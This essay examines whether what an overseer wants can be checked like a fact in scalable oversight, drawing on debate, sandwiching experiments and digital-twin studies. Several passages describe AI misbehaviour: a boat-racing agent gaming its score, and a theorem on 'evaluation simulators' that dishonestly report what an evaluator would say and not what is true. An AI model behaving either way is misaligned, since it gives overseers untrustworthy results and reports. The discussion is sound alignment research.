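# Whether What an Overseer Wants Is a Fact That Oversight Can Check

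## What does it mean to treat an overseer's wants as facts?

An overseer is a person whose judgement trains or checks an AI system, such as a user who accepts or rejects its work, a developer who writes down how it should behave, or a rater paid to mark the better of two answers. Some of their judgements are plainly factual, such as whether a program runs, while others depend on what somebody wanted. Researchers disagree about whether what a person wanted is also a fact, about a human mind, that oversight can check as it checks facts about chemistry or code.

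*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that makes this question hard. A user asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson, and it returns a complete essay in a neutral, formal tone. After a few lines she feels that something is off but can't say what, so she asks for "maybe a unique tone?" The chatbot asks which tone, and she isn't sure, except that it should be different. The next draft is too personal and emotional, and the revision is so toned down that it feels distant. She realises only several turns later that she wants an emotionally restrained narrative that still reveals something personal.

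Kim and colleagues made this user up to motivate a training method, but real people run into a similar problem. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of people writing email with AI help, some participants described the tone they wanted with a single label such as "polite" or "casual", then often realised that the label missed the nuance they intended. They seem to have had a nuance in mind but lacked the words for it, whereas the essay writer may not have had one in mind yet. Someone reading only the messages would struggle to tell the two situations apart.

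Now suppose an overseer has to grade the first draft. Did the chatbot do what she wanted?

### Oversight and intent alignment

Grading one essay is oversight on a small scale. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The two are not always kept separate in practice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, cites the 2016 paper for something close to the 2022 definition. Proposed methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and splitting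 a hard evaluation into smaller ones that a person can manage. These methods are supposed to help a person reach a correct judgement that she could not have reached alone, but it isn't obvious what a correct judgement of the essay would be.

Much of this work aims at intent alignment. The usual definition comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. H's preference for oranges exists before A goes shopping, whereas nothing in the essay story shows that the user began with a comparable preference about tone. Christiano did not think his definition settled such cases. He called "what H wants" "even more problematic than 'trying'",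 and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

Developers still rely on the notion. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organises its description of how its models should behave around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that much current safety research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition of alignment. It also lists as unsolved the problem of defining a user's true goals when her preferences are malleable, constructed or incomplete. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while being asked about it, instead of recalling it from memory. An incomplete preference ranks some pairs of options but not others.

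### Six things that "what she wants" may name

Part of the trouble is that the phrase has several meanings. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets that a designer might set for an AI system serving one person. To see how much these targets differ for the essay, suppose that the user is applying for a scholarship, that the hard lesson is how she lost a friend by repeating a secret, and that nearly all the drafts she has kept from earlier sessions are funny.

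| Target | What the system does | The essay this could call for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Any personal essay about a hard lesson. The rejected draft qualifies. After her second message, so does one in the voice of a pirate. |
| Expressed intentions | What she intends it to do | Something less stock than the first draft, if that is what she meant by "unique" |
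| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | A funny one |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A plain account full of particulars, if that is what the scholarship committee rewards |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Perhaps none: questions that get her to write it herself |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | One from which no reader could identify the friend or learn the secret |

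Gabriel finds a problem with relying on any of the first five alone. An AI that follows instructions may take them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but following them requires understanding implied meaning and the culture behind it, and a person can intend something foolish, misinformed or cruel.

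Revealed preferences are attractive because somebody can observe the behaviour, but that behaviour is hard to interpret. Designers often summarise a person's wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, and Gabriel points out that many reward functions fit the same observed behaviour. Behaviour is also reliable evidence only about choices that people actually face, and this user's saved drafts may include nothing like a scholarship essay. People who have had little also learn to want less, so their choices can understate what they would ask for in better circumstances.

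Informed preferences are one kind of idealised preference, which is what a person would want under better conditions, such as with full information and time to think. To find them, someone has to correct the preferences she actually shows, and Gabriel concedes that the approach is then "no longer strictly empiricist". Interests are further still from her own point of view, because an outsider may know better than she does what is good for her, and she is not entitled to something just because it is in her interest. Gabriel ends up favouring values, or more exactly principles based on people's beliefs about value, because principles can combine the other targets and set limits on them, though somebody then has to choose the principles.

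"Want" here covers intentions, preferences and endorsements. A person endorses an outcome when, after considering it, she approves of it or of her own desire for it. An instruction is evidence of a want. Her interests are separate, since something may be good for her even if she does not want it in any of these senses.

What she ought to want is also a separate question. Gabriel holds that we can't work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe. A reader can agree with him and still think that what this user wants is a fact about her, just as a historian can establish what a general intended without approving of the war.

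AI developers draw up similar lists for their products. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing as things to attend to. In one of its examples, a user who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want the content changed. Claude should look for the "most plausible interpretation" of what people want, balance the five considerations, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. This is sensible advice for most requests, but the user in the essay story could not answer the clarifying question she was asked.

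### The reduction claim

The reduction claim is the claim that every question about what an overseer wants is a factual question about the overseer, to be checked like any other fact. It sounds like a single claim. It combines three, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. There is a true answer to the question of what she wants.
2. Evidence can reveal that answer.
3. The answer stays the same whoever asks and however they ask.

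Chemistry ordinarily satisfies all three. A pure liquid has a boiling point at a given pressure, a thermometer can measure it, and the chemist's choice of words does not change it. With wants, each part can fail while another holds. Suppose the essay writer had a definite tone in mind on Monday, told nobody, wrote nothing down and has since forgotten it. There was a true answer, but no evidence can now reveal it. Or suppose she gives a clear, sincere reply whenever somebody asks. Her replies are easy to record, but they conflict, because she prefers the restrained essay if she sees the emotional draft first and the emotional essay if she sees the formal draft first.

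Consistent answers alone are weak evidence of what an overseer wants. If a form arrives with "formal" already ticked and she never changes it, her answer will be the same every time but may reflect only how the form was laid out.

Irving and Askell (2019) accept the first part in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They believe the right answer to a question about a person's values "exists as a meaningful concept", even though people will sometimes be unable to give it because they are biased, lack expertise and have limited time to think. They do not take the other two parts for granted. They expect some ways of asking to produce better answers than others, and they call for experiments to find out which ones work.

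### Underdetermined and indeterminate questions

A question is underdetermined when the available evidence does not settle it, whether or not it has a true answer, and indeterminate when it has no single true answer.

When the essay writer rejects the first draft, she may dislike its formality, neutral mood, length or choice of lesson. The rejection alone doesn't show which, but further drafts may settle it. There may, however, be no fact about which tone she wanted when she typed her first request. She may have had a latent preference that the drafts uncovered, or she may have constructed one while reading them, in which case she wanted no particular tone at the start. Kim and colleagues assume a latent preference in their formal model, but they grant that real users may construct their intents entirely through the interaction.

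Underdetermined and indeterminate questions look alike to an overseer, because the evidence so far has settled neither. More evidence may help with an underdetermined question, but no amount of it will give an indeterminate question a single true answer.

Some questions seem to have no definite answer only because they are incomplete. "What does she want?" may have no single answer, while "which draft did she choose first?" and "which would she choose after a day's thought?" each have one. A standard of interpretation is a rule for which facts about a person settle what she wants, and "her first choice" and "her choice after a day's thought" are two such standards. Most of Gabriel's targets can also serve as standards, which is how one user with one history could call for so many different essays. Irving and Askell also allow for choosing a standard when they divide the alignment problem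 into parts, first finding a satisfactory definition of human values and then gathering data "in a manner compatible with the definition".

Once there is a standard for interpreting what a person wants, what she wants is often a question of fact. The dispute is about where the standard comes from. A commenter on Shah (2018), *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning what people care about from their behaviour, argues that a person's goals are not "objective facts about the universe that you can just learn". Many goals fit the same actions, and brain data need interpreting too, so somebody has to specify how to interpret the evidence. A separate exchange under the post concerns the difficult judgement calls involved in ranking the courses of action open to a person. One participant holds that a best way of making those calls exists in principle, though it need not be independent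 of people's own judgement. If there is likewise a best way to interpret what a person wants, the standard is something to discover. Otherwise somebody has to choose it, and two careful people could choose differently without either being wrong about her.

### What depends on the claim

Suppose two raters grade the first draft. One passes it because it did what the user asked. The other fails it because the overseer turned it down. If the reduction claim holds, the question has one true answer, and at least one rater is wrong. The overseer can then handle the disagreement as she would one between two chemists with different readings, by collecting more evidence, having the raters argue it out, or bringing in a better-informed judge. An experimenter could test any of these methods against an answer key, the set of answers that an experiment treats as correct when scoring judgements. Methods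 for checking facts would also work for checking wants, and progress on one would carry over to the other.

If the claim fails, the consequences depend on which part fails. If there is a true answer that evidence cannot reveal, the raters still disagree about a fact, but the overseer cannot check which of them is right. The sensible course may then be to act in a way that does little harm under either answer. If the answer depends on how the question is asked, the wording of the question, the order of the drafts and the identity of the asker need as much attention as the reply. In the essay story, the asker is the AI system under assessment.

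When a question has no single true answer, two raters who disagree may both have all the facts right. Someone then has to decide, not only discover, which standard applies to this user and who gets to pick it. If nobody notices that there is a decision to make, the grade may still go into the training data, and the standard will usually be the one that the raters' instructions happened to imply.

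## What is the case for saying that wants are ordinary facts?

Courts often have to establish what somebody wanted, and they do it with ordinary evidence. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1885, company directors had issued a prospectus inviting the public to lend money for finishing alterations to the buildings, buying horses and vans, and developing a supply of fish. An investor who lost money sued them for deceit. The directors' lawyers argued that the prospectus only stated an intention, but the judges held that a statement of intention is a statement of fact. Lord Justice Bowen granted that a man's state of mind is very difficult to prove, but called it "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". To find the directors' real intention, the judges looked at the company's affairs. It owed £5,000 to its bankers, another £5,000 on a second mortgage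 and large sums to tradesmen, and the directors had discussed its finances at their meetings. The judges concluded that the directors had wanted the money to pay debts.

This is a strong and sensible form of the reduction claim. Bowen thought a judgement about a want is true or false, and open to evidence, in the same way as a judgement about a debt, though he did not think wants were easy to discover.

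### Minds are part of the world

Philosophers have a more general argument for the same conclusion. Wants are states of a mind, and minds are part of the world, so what a person wants must depend on how the world is. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. A supervenes on B if two things cannot differ in A without differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco landscape down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy would sell for much less than the original, but it must have the same shapes and colours in the same places, because those supervene on the arrangement of the molecules.

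Donald Davidson applied the idea to minds in 1970, suggesting that two events cannot be alike in every physical respect but differ in some mental respect. Nearly everyone accepts some version of this, even dualists, who think the mind is not physical. Philosophers disagree about whether an exception is impossible in the strictest sense or only contrary to the laws of nature.

Suppose the essay writer from the previous section has an exact double, with the same brain, past and drafts on her screen. It is hard to deny that if one of them wants a restrained essay, the other does too. If two people could be alike in every other respect and still want different things, no evidence about either of them could show what she wanted.

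But the argument establishes less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supervenience is necessary but not sufficient for reducing one kind of fact to another. Supervenience also leaves open why the dependence holds and what it consists in. Even if the forger's copy is just as beautiful as the original, knowing that would not tell us how beautiful either one is, or which features of the canvas make it so. Similarly, we can be certain that the essay writer's wants depend on facts about her without knowing whether the relevant facts are her first message, her reaction to the second draft or what she would say tomorrow.

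Supervenience does not guarantee that there is a fact about what someone wants. Two men with exactly the same hair can't differ in whether they are bald, yet there may be no fact about whether either is bald. Similarly, if the essay writer wanted no particular tone when she typed her request, neither did her double.

Getting from physical facts to wants therefore requires a further claim. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, examine one that they associate with Davidson and David Lewis. Suppose an ideally rational interpreter knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla, but at first knows nothing about her mind or what her words mean. Lewis and Davidson held that he could work out what she believes and desires if he also had the right principles of interpretation, such as a principle of charity. Much depends on these principles. As Hattiangadi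 and Stefánsson point out, three people who each read Karla charitably, in the everyday sense, will read her differently if their own beliefs and desires differ. Lewis accepted that some desires are indeterminate, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but he thought that if the principles left much more than that unsettled, we had not yet found all of them. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis's theory and traces several common objections to misunderstandings of it.

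### People read each other's wants all the time

Everyday examples support this view better than metaphysical arguments do. Suppose someone asks an assistant to cut a paragraph to 100 words for a conference abstract, and the assistant deletes everything after the hundredth word. The assistant has misunderstood what the person wanted, and it would be odd to call this a difference of opinion about interpretation. Most requests, like this one, have one obvious correct reading, which competent people find without noticing that they are interpreting.

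Psychologists have measured how accurately people infer what others intend or think. In *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System*, 24 participants correctly inferred intentions about 91% of the time for their romantic partners, 90% for themselves and 89% for strangers, so familiarity helped only slightly. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* reports that people infer others' thoughts better than chance, but not very accurately. It examines two sources that people draw on when they try to read a stranger, one of which is what the stranger says. The two findings need not conflict, because the papers measure different things, and the intention behind an action may well be easier to guess than a passing thought.

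These successes are good evidence that many wants are facts and that other people can discover them. They come mostly from cases in which the person already had a want and could express it or act on it. In everyday life, a rough answer is also usually good enough. The judges in 1885 only had to choose between debts on one side and vans, buildings and fish on the other.

The same judges also faced a harder question about a mind, and they had a legal rule for answering it. The investor admitted that he had lent the money partly because of his own mistaken belief that the loan would give him a claim on the company's property, and that he would not have lent without that belief. The judges did not have to decide whether this mistake mattered more than the false prospectus, because under the rule it was enough that the false statement had contributed materially to his decision. Bowen could therefore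 treat the rest as "a mere question of fact". An overseer judging the tone of an essay has no such body of law to consult.

### An answer the person cannot give yet

Oversight mostly has to deal with cases in which people cannot simply say what they want. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the fullest defence of the claim that wants are ordinary facts in these cases too. Irving and Askell think a question can have a right answer that people are unable to give. They may know too little medicine or law to say whether an injury amounts to malpractice, or be unable to do all the thinking needed to design the best transit system. Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one people would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as they liked, and had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases. Alignment could then mean matching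 "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed", which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

Unlike supervenience, this definition identifies which facts count, namely those about what she would say under those conditions. It also explains how she can be wrong about her own wants, which an account of wants as facts needs to do.

Nobody can give a rater unlimited time and all the world's knowledge, so Irving and Askell turn to debate, which might approximate the result of having both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins, the other loses, and both are trained to win as often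 as they can. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call central and leave for experiments to test.

A short debate can settle a large question because the debaters follow only one of the many possible lines of argument. Suppose one system, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. No judge could check them all, so Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures is too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They split that half again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished proof quickly can handle the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters and enough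 rounds, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit.

Debate has since become the leading method of scalable oversight, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)* reports that debate made human judges more accurate but gave weaker AI judges no comparable help in most settings.

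### Alaska or Bali?

In 2018 and 2019, Irving and his co-authors explained debate with a question about what someone wants, "Where should I go on vacation?" The judge is the traveller. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. In one version, the debater for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and Bali wins. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds a second line of argument, about the weather, and a tree of other moves the debaters could have made. Some of these moves concern the world, some concern the traveller, and several concern both.

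| Move | What it concerns | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The passport won't arrive in time | The world | The passport office's processing times |
| Expedited service takes two weeks | The world | The same |
| Bali is way too hot | Both | A thermometer gives the temperature, but "too" depends on her |
| You prefer too hot to too cold | The person | Her own report, or her past holidays |
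| Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer | Both | Weather records, and whether she finds such weather pleasant |
| It's January | The world | A calendar |
| You hate jet lag | The person | Her own report |
| The remedy hasn't worked for you before | The person, though it is not a want | Her memory |
| That drawback is insignificant beside the length of the trip | Both | The length of the trip, and how much the drawback matters to her |

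Statements about the traveller are accepted as easily as statements about the calendar, which is the example's most attractive feature for anyone who accepts the reduction claim. "You prefer too hot to too cold" is a short factual statement that the judge is well placed to check, and a debater who got it wrong would probably lose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* also mixes the two kinds of question. Its list of things that AI systems might debate includes the solution to some algebraic equations, which restaurant to visit for dinner, and which of two immigration policies is better for society. The paper says that the winner is straightforward to identify in the algebra case, but does not say so of the restaurant.

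The holiday example also depends on substantial assumptions. In Irving and Askell's version, the assistant knows people's values before the debate starts. In the 2018 version, the proof that debate finds the best destination is that if Alice names anything less than the best, Bob names something better and wins. This proof works only "if the human judge is able to rank pairs of vacation destinations", which a traveller with incomplete preferences cannot do for every pair.

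Irving and colleagues do consider this possibility. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska differ so much that nobody can confidently say which is better. To win, Bob would have to show an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including those the traveller considers incomparable with it. The rule is reasonable, but they present it as a way for a debater to admit ignorance. If the traveller does not rank the two places, there is no ranking for Alice to be ignorant of, so the rule treats an indeterminate question as merely underdetermined.

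The prime number debate could not run into this trouble because it ends with the question of whether a number is prime, and the answer doesn't depend on what the judge thinks. The holiday debate sometimes ends with a question that can be settled by checking a calendar, and sometimes with the traveller asking herself how much a long flight would bother her.

Irving and Askell are not sure that reflective equilibrium has a definite meaning for real people. They cite Sugden's objection that a human is not a perfectly rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell", and they note that people make moral judgements with a messy combination of brain areas, in which reasoning has only a limited role. If there is no such rational being, removing a person's errors may not leave one definite set of wants. Other philosophers have raised similar objections to idealised preferences. Irving and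 Askell also expect people to go on disagreeing at reflective equilibrium. In such cases, they count an AI as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and acts accordingly, if necessary by doing nothing.

So their belief that a right answer exists is more a working assumption than a finding, though it gives their proposed experiments a goal.

### Being wrong about a want

Christiano's account of alignment, which depends on what the AI is trying to do, also fits the view that wants are ordinary facts. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, his example of misalignment was an AI that works for a future full of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish. On his 2018 definition, an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or foresee a side effect without realising that the operator would mind. These are gaps in its knowledge rather than faults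 in its motives. The assistant should also decide when to ask the operator about her preferences by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be.

This puts wants among the things an AI can be mistaken about. Better information about the operator makes it a better assistant, just as better information about shipping times would. The view is coherent and plainly right about apples and oranges, but it does not show that every want exists for an AI to discover. An AI can sincerely try to do what the essay writer wants even when she has no settled want about tone. Its motives would pass Christiano's test, but an overseer grading the draft would have nothing to compare it with.

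### What would follow if the claim were true?

Suppose wants are ordinary facts, so that every question about what an overseer wants has a single true answer that evidence can reveal. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, describe the formal version of this assumption, which they find throughout the theory of scalable oversight. It treats our true preferences as a function from the state of the world to the desired action, one that is hard for us to compute and easy for an AI. Wants then become another hard factual subject, and overseers already have trouble with those.

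Judges make mistakes, and these can greatly increase the number of mistakes an AI makes while learning from them. Lechner and colleagues model debate as a learning problem in which the AI sees only the judge's verdicts, never the right answers. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d times k. Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where the learner's error rate settles at roughly the rate of wrong labels. Oversight also gets harder as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* cites Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games and found that debate did best for a given gap in ability, but that oversight succeeded less often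 in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

A more basic difficulty is getting an AI to report what it has worked out. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study questions whose answers the developers cannot observe. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the AI considers most probable. In one example, an AI learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the AI could fit them perfectly either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer would say. These two policies later give different labels to code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. An AI that follows the engineer in those cases is called an "evaluation simulator".

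They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will be an evaluation simulator, and so dishonest. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that judges the AI only by its behaviour may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second result does not establish how likely this is, and it does not rule out success for methods that look inside the system. Both results assume that each question clearly names one thing with a definite value. For questions about wants, this assumption holds if the reduction claim is true.

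Whether wants escape this problem depends on what a want is. If the overseer wants whatever she would approve of today, she is the authority on what she wants, and an AI that predicts her approval is right. But this definition leaves out the answer that Irving and Askell believe in, which she cannot yet give. If their definition is correct, her answers today can be wrong, and errors caused by bias are likely to follow a pattern, which is the condition for the harsher of the two theorems. Suppose the essay writer always marks the emotional draft as what she wanted when she has just read the formal one. An AI that learned this pattern perfectly would tell her that she wants the emotional draft, even if it believed that she would choose the restrained one after a day's thought.

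## How do experiments give a want a right answer?

To test debate on the essay writer, an experimenter would need an answer key, so she would have to know the right tone before the debate began.

### What an answer key reveals

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) illustrates how much depends on the answer key. The experimenters picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it only paid for research into them and then lost interest.

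Each participant chose a statement and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. She then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short turns, and chose again. Participants in a comparison condition called consultancy instead questioned a single copy, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. The experimenters analysed judgements from 507 people in five conditions, including 92 in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy.

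Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above chance (50%). Consultancy made little difference, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after.

Without the answer key, consultancy would have looked like the better method. After a consultancy, 34 of 80 participants switched statements, and average confidence rose by 16 points. After reading a debate, 23 of 92 switched, and average confidence rose by 10 points. But 18 of the 34 who switched after a consultancy moved from the true statement to the false one, compared with 4 of the 23 who switched after a debate.

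For this reason the experimenters required topics with an objectively verifiable answer. They considered subjects on which people hold strong political views, but left them out because a change of opinion would not show that anyone's judgement had improved. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Questions about the history of supersonic flight are crisp, while questions about the tone of an essay are fuzzy. Fuzzy questions can still have right answers. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down the criteria.

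### Writing the want down in advance

The most direct way to get an answer key for a want is to write the want down before the experiment starts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does this for website design. It uses sandwiching, in which a capable AI model sits between a non-expert who has to supervise it and an expert who can tell whether the non-expert succeeded. The non-expert wants a website but can't specify it properly. The model questions her and writes a product requirements document, which lists what the site must do. The expert then scores this document against what the non-expert wanted.

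Zhou and colleagues derived the wants from real websites. They collected each site's components and public descriptions and had a language model turn these into a requirements document, which became the user's "true intent". They also made up the short request that a non-expert might type, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The score is the fraction of the hidden document's requirements that the new document meets. In the main experiment, on 37 cases, one language model played the user, with the hidden document in its instructions, and another did the expert's marking.

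Their method breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each decision, the system asks the user to select or rank options, and she can also reply that she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system then summarises her answers and revises the rest of the tree. Compared with ordinary conversation, this raised the score from 0.503 to 0.670 with GPT-5, from 0.565 to 0.618 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

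The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, comes from the Gemini result. It overstates the gain because ordinary conversation with Gemini did worse than no conversation. Without conversation, Google's coding tool scored 0.464 from the short request alone.

Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases, and the scores again rose as this person answered more questions. But the hired user also worked from requirements that the researchers had supplied, rather than from their own wish for a website.

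This design assumes that a true answer exists and that asking about it does not change it, since the hidden document stays the same whatever the system asks. It tests whether evidence can reveal that answer. The results are encouraging, because a series of easy questions recovered more of the document than free conversation did.

One of the paper's checks suggests that the intent was less fixed than it seems. Human annotators read a requirements document and an unfinished dialogue, then answered the system's next question on the user's behalf. They only had to select or rank options, yet they agreed just 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but some probably arose because no document settles every question about a website, so two people could read it correctly and still answer differently. Zhou and colleagues used the answers on which the annotators agreed as the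 gold standard for testing their simulated user, which excluded the cases where the document may not have settled the answer.

### Is a fixed intent realistic?

A defender of this design can reply that people often know what they want before they ask for it. A builder works from drawings. A company replacing its payroll software must follow tax rules and contracts that don't change when someone asks about them. The person who needed a 100-word abstract knew the limit before she opened the chatbot. In these cases the want already exists, often in writing, and the hard part is conveying it or checking that the AI has met it.

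I think the reply is right about these tasks, but it fits the requests in the experiment less well.

One request comes from someone who wants a site where people without technical skills can find attractive website templates, preview them and start using them quickly. The "true intent" document behind it specifies more than 300 WordPress templates, filters for particular page-building tools, a three-step guide for new users, and advice to import a complete template only into a new or blank site. Hardly anyone who typed that request would have all this in mind. The document describes a finished product, whose makers probably settled many of the details while building it. The experiment treats those decisions as what the user wanted from the start.

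This affects the scores. In one case the hired user asked for a tool to monitor how fast a website loads in different countries. When the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be and what should count as slow, the user accepted the recommended settings. The finished document lost marks for leaving out command-line access, which the original product had. A customer happy with the recommended settings might never have missed it.

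Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. Penalising the model whenever the simulated user replied that it didn't care raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the hidden document raised it to 0.559. Outside an experiment there is usually no hidden document, so a developer would have to rely on the user's reactions.

An experiment with a fixed intent is therefore a good test of whether a system can get information out of someone who has it. A system that fails this test is unlikely to do better with the essay writer, but one that passes may still fail with her because she has no document to consult.

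### Using people's own answers as the key

An experimenter can also ask real people what they think and hide their answers from the AI. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played economic games for real money. A language model used the interview to predict each person's survey answers. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

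The repeat provides a benchmark, because a model can't reasonably be expected to match a person every time if she gives the same answer only 80% of the time. Park and colleagues' original headline result was that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own, as Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Twin-2K-500*. Park and colleagues have since revised their paper, and the current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

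| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of any individual, already achieves 75% of people's own consistency. The interview adds about ten percentage points, which is a real gain but much smaller than "85% as accurate" suggests.

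Later researchers often found that models captured even less about individuals. Toubia and colleagues put 500 questions to 2,058 people and published the answers so that others could build "digital twins", language models that imitate one person based on that person's earlier answers. On new questions, the twins scored about 72%, compared with about 82% for people's own repeated answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that, on the same data, giving everyone the average answer to each question scored 75.6%, while the twins scored 72.7%.

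Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with many of the same people, on topics such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins were 74.8% accurate. A model given only demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%, and one given no information about them scored 73.4%. For each question, Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found similar results with other models. Accuracy on decision tasks ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30.

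Park and colleagues' revised paper gives some reason for more optimism. Their best-informed simulations matched the actual person's answers on 73% of questions, while a generic simulation matched on only 64%, so they captured something about the individual. These results may be better partly because the interviews and surveys covered similar topics to the questions being predicted, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about quite new subjects.

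The simulations did worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, and those who were generous the first time were usually generous the second time. So the participants had fairly stable tendencies, but two hours of conversation about their lives did not enable the model to predict them. We would expect this if a true answer can exist even when the available evidence doesn't reveal it.

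### What a repeated answer can establish

This design assumes that whatever a person says when asked is the right answer, so the experimenter has already chosen a standard of interpretation. She can then test whether the answer can be inferred from other evidence, and whether the person gives it again two weeks later. She learns little about whether the answer would change if the question were worded differently, because the wording normally stays the same. Toubia and colleagues, for example, deliberately gave each participant the same version of every experiment both times.

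The assumption causes trouble when people make mistakes. One question in *Twin-2K-500* asks for the number of African countries. Zhang and Ma found that the twins built on one model gave the correct answer, which is 54, 99.95% of the time. If a participant had guessed 40, her twin lost marks for answering correctly. The problem is obvious here because anyone can look up the number. If Irving and Askell are right, a person's answer about what she wants can also be mistaken, but no reference source lists the correct answer.

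A changed answer is also hard to interpret. Participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. Suppose the essay writer chooses the restrained draft on Monday and the emotional one two weeks later. She may have clicked on the wrong draft or changed her mind, and in either case there could have been a true answer on both days. But she may also have had no settled preference on either day, and the retest score would be the same.

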